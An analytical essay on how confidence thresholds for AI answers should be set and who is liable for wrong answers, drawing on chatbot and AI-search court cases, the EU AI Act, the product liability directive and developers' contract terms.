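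A floor could also vary by subject, for instance 0.95 for drug doses and none for film trivia. This protects patients without restricting the quiz company, but the software has to recognise the subject of each question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are about doses, and the software recognises 90% of those but also mistakes 5% of the other questions for dose questions. It then applies the 0.95 floor to 45 dose questions and about 48 others, and misses 5 dose questions. A hospital can avoid both errors by applying the stricter floor to every question its dosing assistant receives.

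If the only rule is a minimum confidence score, an operator can easily satisfy it without being careful. In the clean condition of Sánchez's audit, a minimum of 0.9 would have withheld none of GPT-5.6-sol's wrong answers. An operator who profits from answering could also inflate the scores deliberately. POGO points out that confidence scales differ between face-recognition systems, so the same number doesn't provide the same protection in each. It would be better to set a maximum error rate, such as 5% of answers about doses, and have an independent party measure it on a sample of the operator's real questions.

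### Approval for looser settings

Cloud providers already require approval for some changes to their filters for harmful content. Microsoft lets all customers of its AI cloud service adjust how severe content must be before the filters act, but they need permission to turn the filters partly or fully off.

An operator could apply to lower a factual threshold by submitting the results of the test described earlier, including the error rate at the setting it wants, and explaining who the errors would harm. Preparing the application might be enough to make a careless operator notice the problem. A reviewer could reject an operator whose customers would suffer most of the harm, though a developer acting as reviewer would have a conflict of interest because the operator pays it.

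Approval can also exclude people with good reasons. Microsoft considers these content filter requests only from customers who are in an eligible programme or managed by one of its account teams, and one of its guides says that customers can't currently become managed. Under a similar rule for factual thresholds, a small clinic might be unable to apply even if a specialist checked every answer, while a large company with no such check could apply. The delay and paperwork are worthwhile for a product that gives the public legal or medical answers, but hardly for a film quiz.

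### Labels that survive copying

An operator that allows low-confidence answers can label them as guesses. The label is more likely to reach later readers if it is part of the sentence, as in "Probably April 2014 (a guess, about 60% likely to be right)". A coloured bar beside the answer disappears when somebody copies the text into an email.

The terms for AWS's Bedrock service forbid customers and their users from removing the watermarks and other data that identify a model's output as AI-generated. A developer could impose the same rule on labels that mark an answer as uncertain, so that an operator would breach its contract if its software deleted them. Existing watermarks couldn't replace these labels, because they show where a text came from but not whether it is correct.

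Anyone who wants to deceive can delete the label, so it mainly helps people who forward an answer in a hurry. Many people probably do this, judging by what people told Warren and colleagues about sharing answers.

### Logs of the setting in force

An operator's software could record the threshold with every answer, along with the confidence score, the model version and the person who last changed the setting. An auditor could use this log to distinguish an operator who never changed the default from one who lowered the threshold after its own test had shown the harm of doing so. The log wouldn't prevent errors, but it could also help a court decide who is responsible for a wrong answer.

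Amazon wouldn't say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds, so the public couldn't tell how many police forces followed its advice. POGO wants police to disclose the thresholds they use. That would help, but Washington County would have reported "none", which doesn't reveal how weak the displayed matches were. A useful log for a language model would therefore include the scores of the answers people saw and the share of questions that got an answer. It needn't include the questions, which may be private.

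Operators with the most to hide have the strongest reason to turn off logging, so doing so should require permission. Microsoft similarly requires customers to get approval before modifying its abuse monitoring.

### Models with open weights

Floors, approvals and compulsory logs work only if someone other than the operator controls part of the system. An operator with a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without the developer's filter or log, and can retrain it to answer everything. Retraining may not be necessary, since Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma abstain far less without it.

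This limits how strict a floor on hosted models can usefully be. If the floor cuts a support desk's profits enough, the company can switch to an open model, and nobody outside the company will know what threshold it uses. The developer of an open model can still help careless operators by setting a cautious default, since many won't change it. An operator that profits from the errors is unlikely to change its behavior unless a regulator or court can hold it to a standard that applies whichever model it runs.

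## Assigning responsibility for wrong answers

One standard is that whoever controls the threshold should pay for the errors it lets through, because that person can prevent them by raising it and will take them more seriously if they cost money. But the person who controls the threshold often isn't the one who knows how many errors to expect. A user can move a slider marked "more answers" without realising that four in ten of the extra answers will be wrong. The developer may know that figure from its tests, while an operator it has never met picks the setting.

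Ignorance can't be a complete excuse, because an operator could then escape responsibility by never testing its threshold. It seems fairer to hold people responsible for errors they could have foreseen with reasonable effort, and to require anyone who already knows the error rate to disclose it. Reasonable effort for an operator includes marking a few hundred answers, while a user can do little more than read a clear warning.

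Suppose a hotel chain in Germany has built a website assistant on another company's model. Ten days before her stay, a guest asks how late she can cancel for free. The model is 60% confident that the limit is two days before arrival, but the real limit is seven. She cancels three days before, and the hotel charges her €600.

The wrong answer could have reached the guest in three ways. The developer might have fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every product, or set a default of 0.8 that the hotel lowered to 0.25 to save staff time. Or the hotel might have kept the 0.8 default. In that case, the assistant first replied "I don't know", and the guest clicked a button to see its guess, which came with a warning that about 4 in 10 such answers are wrong.

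### What liability does to an operator's threshold

For the support desk described earlier, handing a question to a person cost $6 and a wrong answer cost $8. Its best threshold was 0.25 when it counted only these costs, and 0.8 when it also counted its customers' losses, including $32 for each wrong answer.

If the company had to compensate every customer in full for wrong answers, each one would cost it $40, and its best threshold would be 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. That is slightly too cautious, because the company would pay for customers' losses from wrong answers but not for their waiting time.

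Few people sue over $32, however. If the company paid a tenth of its customers' losses, an error would cost it $11.20 and its best threshold would be 0.46. It would have to pay about 69% of the losses for 0.8 to be its best threshold. When losses are small, a regulator who can inspect error rates or a lawsuit on behalf of many customers is likely to have more effect than individual claims.

### Air Canada's chatbot

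*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a situation close to the hotel guest's. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

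Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and hadn't done so. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

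In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer without asking who had built or configured the chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. On this reasoning, a company that gives its customers an assistant is responsible for the assistant's answers, even if a supplier chose how confident it must be before it answers. But Moffatt also had to show that relying on the answer was reasonable, which would have been harder if the chatbot had said it was only 60% sure.

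The *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email exchange among academic lawyers, Steve Hedley called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

### How far a warning protects the developer

In the best-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that Walters had been accused of embezzlement.

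*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's three separate reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and knew the lawsuit he was asking about was more recent than the model's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

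The second reason is the most relevant to thresholds. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a model known to make things up. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. A future claimant could try to supply that evidence, for example by showing that other developers withhold criminal accusations when a model's confidence is below a certain threshold. But leading models' hallucination rates differ so widely that a court might struggle to find a common practice. According to Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI also practically sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

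The warnings helped OpenAI partly because Riehl took them seriously. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the case a year later, doubts that courts will give such warnings the same weight as people come to trust AI more and check its answers less.

A year after the Georgia ruling, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), rejected a similar defence. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The summaries had mixed it up with other companies, and none of the web pages they cited contained that claim. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

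Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a statement is not normally freed from liability just because others can disprove it. The summaries were complete statements with no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every summary.

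The judges held Google responsible because it controlled the AI. Google had introduced it, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes this theory of direct liability as the unusual part of an otherwise ordinary case. The case doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a developer and an operator, though, because Google was both. The publisher also asked only for an order to stop, which doesn't require proof of fault under German law, whereas a claim for compensation generally would. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

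In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge let another defamation case against Google, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), proceed. Starbuck, an activist, complains of 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google relied on the Walters ruling and on its own warnings. The judge replied that the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. She had no record yet of which warnings Google had shown to which users, so she postponed deciding their effect. An operator that wants to rely on warnings should therefore log them along with its threshold.

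The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, so her ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable. The parties treated him as a public figure, which means he must eventually prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge accepted that these letters might help prove that Google knew the statements were false.

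Notice of the error also mattered in the Munich case. The judges left open whether Google had a duty to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained and Google still hadn't checked. After such a complaint, raising the model's general confidence threshold for answering may not help, since the model could be very confident in the false claim. The company needs to withhold answers on that subject or correct them.

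In these defamation cases, the person harmed was the subject of the answer rather than its reader, and had no say in the threshold. A warning may protect that person's reputation if readers believe it, but the person hasn't agreed to take the risk. A pending case in California concerns a user instead. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for delaying his care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The case may test how much a warning excuses when the person who read it is also the one harmed.

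### What the AI Act requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act mostly sets rules for companies to follow in advance, and it gives the hotel guest no claim for her €600. As the Munich judges noted, the Act lets people complain to a regulator but doesn't change their other legal remedies.

Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering questions about hotel cancellations. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

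The Act's roles only roughly match developer, operator and end user. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system professionally. An operator that builds its own assistant on a developer's model is therefore usually the provider of that assistant, while an operator that buys a finished one is a deployer. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, which exempts the crossword solver but not the lawyer's firm.

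Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications and reports whether each applicant holds a required licence. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the tool answers for 60% of applicants and gets 2% of those answers wrong. At 0.5, it answers for 95% and gets 12% of those answers wrong. Applications the tool doesn't answer go to a person.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't specify the confidence threshold at which to measure it. If the provider wrote only "98% accurate", an employer who lowered the threshold to 0.5 would get six times the 2% error rate it expected.

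The European Commission's *Article 13* gives providers a good reason to disclose more. The instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, and a provider that supplies an adjustable threshold can certainly foresee that customers will adjust it. The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider had planned when it first assessed the system's compliance with the Act. The most natural way to satisfy both rules is to publish the error rate and coverage at each threshold. That would do much to solve the problem that the developer knows the error rate but somebody else picks the threshold.

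The employer then has to act on the information. *Article 26* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires deployers to take suitable technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. An employer who chose 0.5 when the instructions allowed nothing below 0.8 would break this rule even if no applicant was harmed.

A deployer can also take over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that took a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

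The original provider is then no longer the provider of the changed system, but it must still help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer that had measured poor calibration on job applications would have to tell the new provider. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

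That exception could encourage developers to forbid high-risk uses in their terms of service and withhold their test results. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit this. Under them, a provider can't exclude such uses merely in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

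### Is moving a threshold a modification?

Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider has tested and described a range of thresholds, it has planned for changes within that range. Such changes shouldn't count as substantial modifications, so the employer who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 remains a deployer.

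The case is harder when a dial runs from 0 to 1 but the provider has tested only settings above 0.8. The provider foresaw that somebody might choose 0.3 but never assessed what would happen. If the law then treated the employer as the provider, a careless company could avoid its duties by offering untested settings. It would make more sense to hold the original provider responsible for the dial it supplied and the employer responsible for ignoring any limit in the instructions. The question is still open. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on how to divide responsibilities between companies.

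An operator with open weights might instead bypass the dial by retraining a hiring tool so that it never abstains. Because the original provider neither planned nor assessed that change, the operator could well become the provider of the changed system. It probably wouldn't become the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, which falls under separate rules in the Act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that one test under those rules is whether the change used at least a third as much computing power as the original training. Training a model to answer more often takes far less than that.

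### Product liability when an answer causes physical damage

People who want compensation may instead turn to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new law on defective products. It covers software, including software that runs over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law.

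The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the hotel guest gets nothing under it. A customer who lost her family photos by following a wrong instruction from a phone maker's assistant might have a claim.

Even then, a court would have to decide whether the wrong instruction was a defect in the software or just bad information. According to the directive's introduction, information isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the older law to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software produces the answer, and a badly chosen threshold is a feature of that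 software. The directive doesn't mention thresholds, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is more like the newspaper's advice or a software defect.

If the software counts as defective, the claimant doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the test as whether the product provides the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking into account all the circumstances, including its labelling. An assistant that gives drug doses at 30% confidence could fail that test even if it included a warning, because the directive's introduction says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

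More than one company may have to pay compensation. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A developer's model could be such a component. According to DataGuidance, a company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer, so an operator that offers an assistant under its own brand can't avoid liability just by blaming its supplier.

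Under the old law, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing updates within the manufacturer's control. This matters for thresholds because an update can make one unreliable even if nobody changes it. If an update reduced the accuracy of answers scored at 0.8 from 80% to 65%, an operator that kept its threshold at 0.8 would pass on many more errors because of a change that the developer caused and could repair.

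Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability, as EUbusiness also notes. Unless safety rules define the term for that product, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. If an operator uses a setting the manufacturer provided, the manufacturer has authorised the change and will find it hard to argue that it was outside its control. Retraining an open model so that it stops abstaining is a much clearer case of modification by the operator.

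These rules give manufacturers a reason to limit how low the setting can go or to test its whole range before sale. They may also discourage manufacturers from offering the setting at all, which would hurt careful operators who have good reasons to adjust it.

### What developers' contracts shift to others

Developers' contracts assign much of the responsibility to operators and users. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, individual users outside Europe had to check answers for accuracy before using or sharing them. The terms capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 made operators responsible for judging whether Claude's output suited their product and required them to tell their own users not to rely on its factual claims without checking them.

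The duty to check answers makes sense for an operator that can test them against its own documents, but less so for a person who asked because she didn't know the answer. Having to check also undercuts the reason for using the product, as the Munich court said of Google's summaries.

A liability cap can leave an operator with most of the loss even when the developer chose the threshold. Suppose the hotel chain pays the developer €20,000 a year, its contract caps claims at one year's fees, and the assistant gives the same wrong answer to 100 guests who each lose €600. The chain owes them €60,000 and can recover at most €20,000 from the developer. A large operator might negotiate a higher cap, or a promise that no more than 5% of answers above a given score will be wrong. A small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

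These contracts don't bind outsiders such as the hotel guest and the Munich publisher, who had no agreement with the developer. An operator's terms with its own customers also have limits. Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it never produced the relevant terms, but one of the lawyers in Daly's exchange wondered whether they would have held up against a consumer anyway. In the EU, consumer law can strike out unfair terms, and the product liability directive bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

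### Who would pay the hotel guest

If the developer fixed the threshold at 0.5, the guest's best claim would still be against the hotel. She has a contract with it, and German contract law generally requires a company that has breached a duty to prove that it wasn't at fault. The hotel could argue that it had no control over the threshold, but it chose to use the assistant, and it could have added its own filter or had the software display the official cancellation rule word for word.

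Her claim against the developer is much weaker, because she has no contract with it and German negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial loss. The hotel could try to recover the €600 from the developer, subject to their contract. So the company with the most control over the threshold might pay nothing, contrary to the control principle. The EU has no special rule to fill this gap. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

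If the hotel lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.25, the case against it is stronger, because it chose to accept more errors to save on staff. A log of the change would make that hard to deny. The developer might share the blame if it had recommended 0.25 for customer service or had published misleading error rates. It is less clear whether the developer should be responsible for allowing a threshold that low. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every way operators will use the threshold, but it may know from its tests that 0.25 lets through a great many errors.

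The guest's claim is weakest if she clicked through to the guess herself. She had read that about 4 in 10 such answers were wrong, and she could have checked by calling reception. The Walters ruling suggests that a court would count both facts against her. German law also allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so she might recover, say, €300 instead of €600.

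But the guess was about the hotel's own cancellation rule, which the hotel knew and she didn't. The hotel could have shown her the rule instead of inviting her to rely on a guess. If she had asked its assistant about the opening hours of a museum across town, making her bear the loss would have been much easier to justify.

The wording of the warning should matter. A reader can use a warning like "about 4 in 10 answers like this are wrong" to decide which replies to check, but not "AI can make mistakes" under every reply. Even a specific number can be misunderstood, as some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed misunderstood what a confidence score meant. Neither the Georgia court nor the Munich court had to decide how specific a warning must be, or how well the reader must have understood it, before the reader bears the loss.
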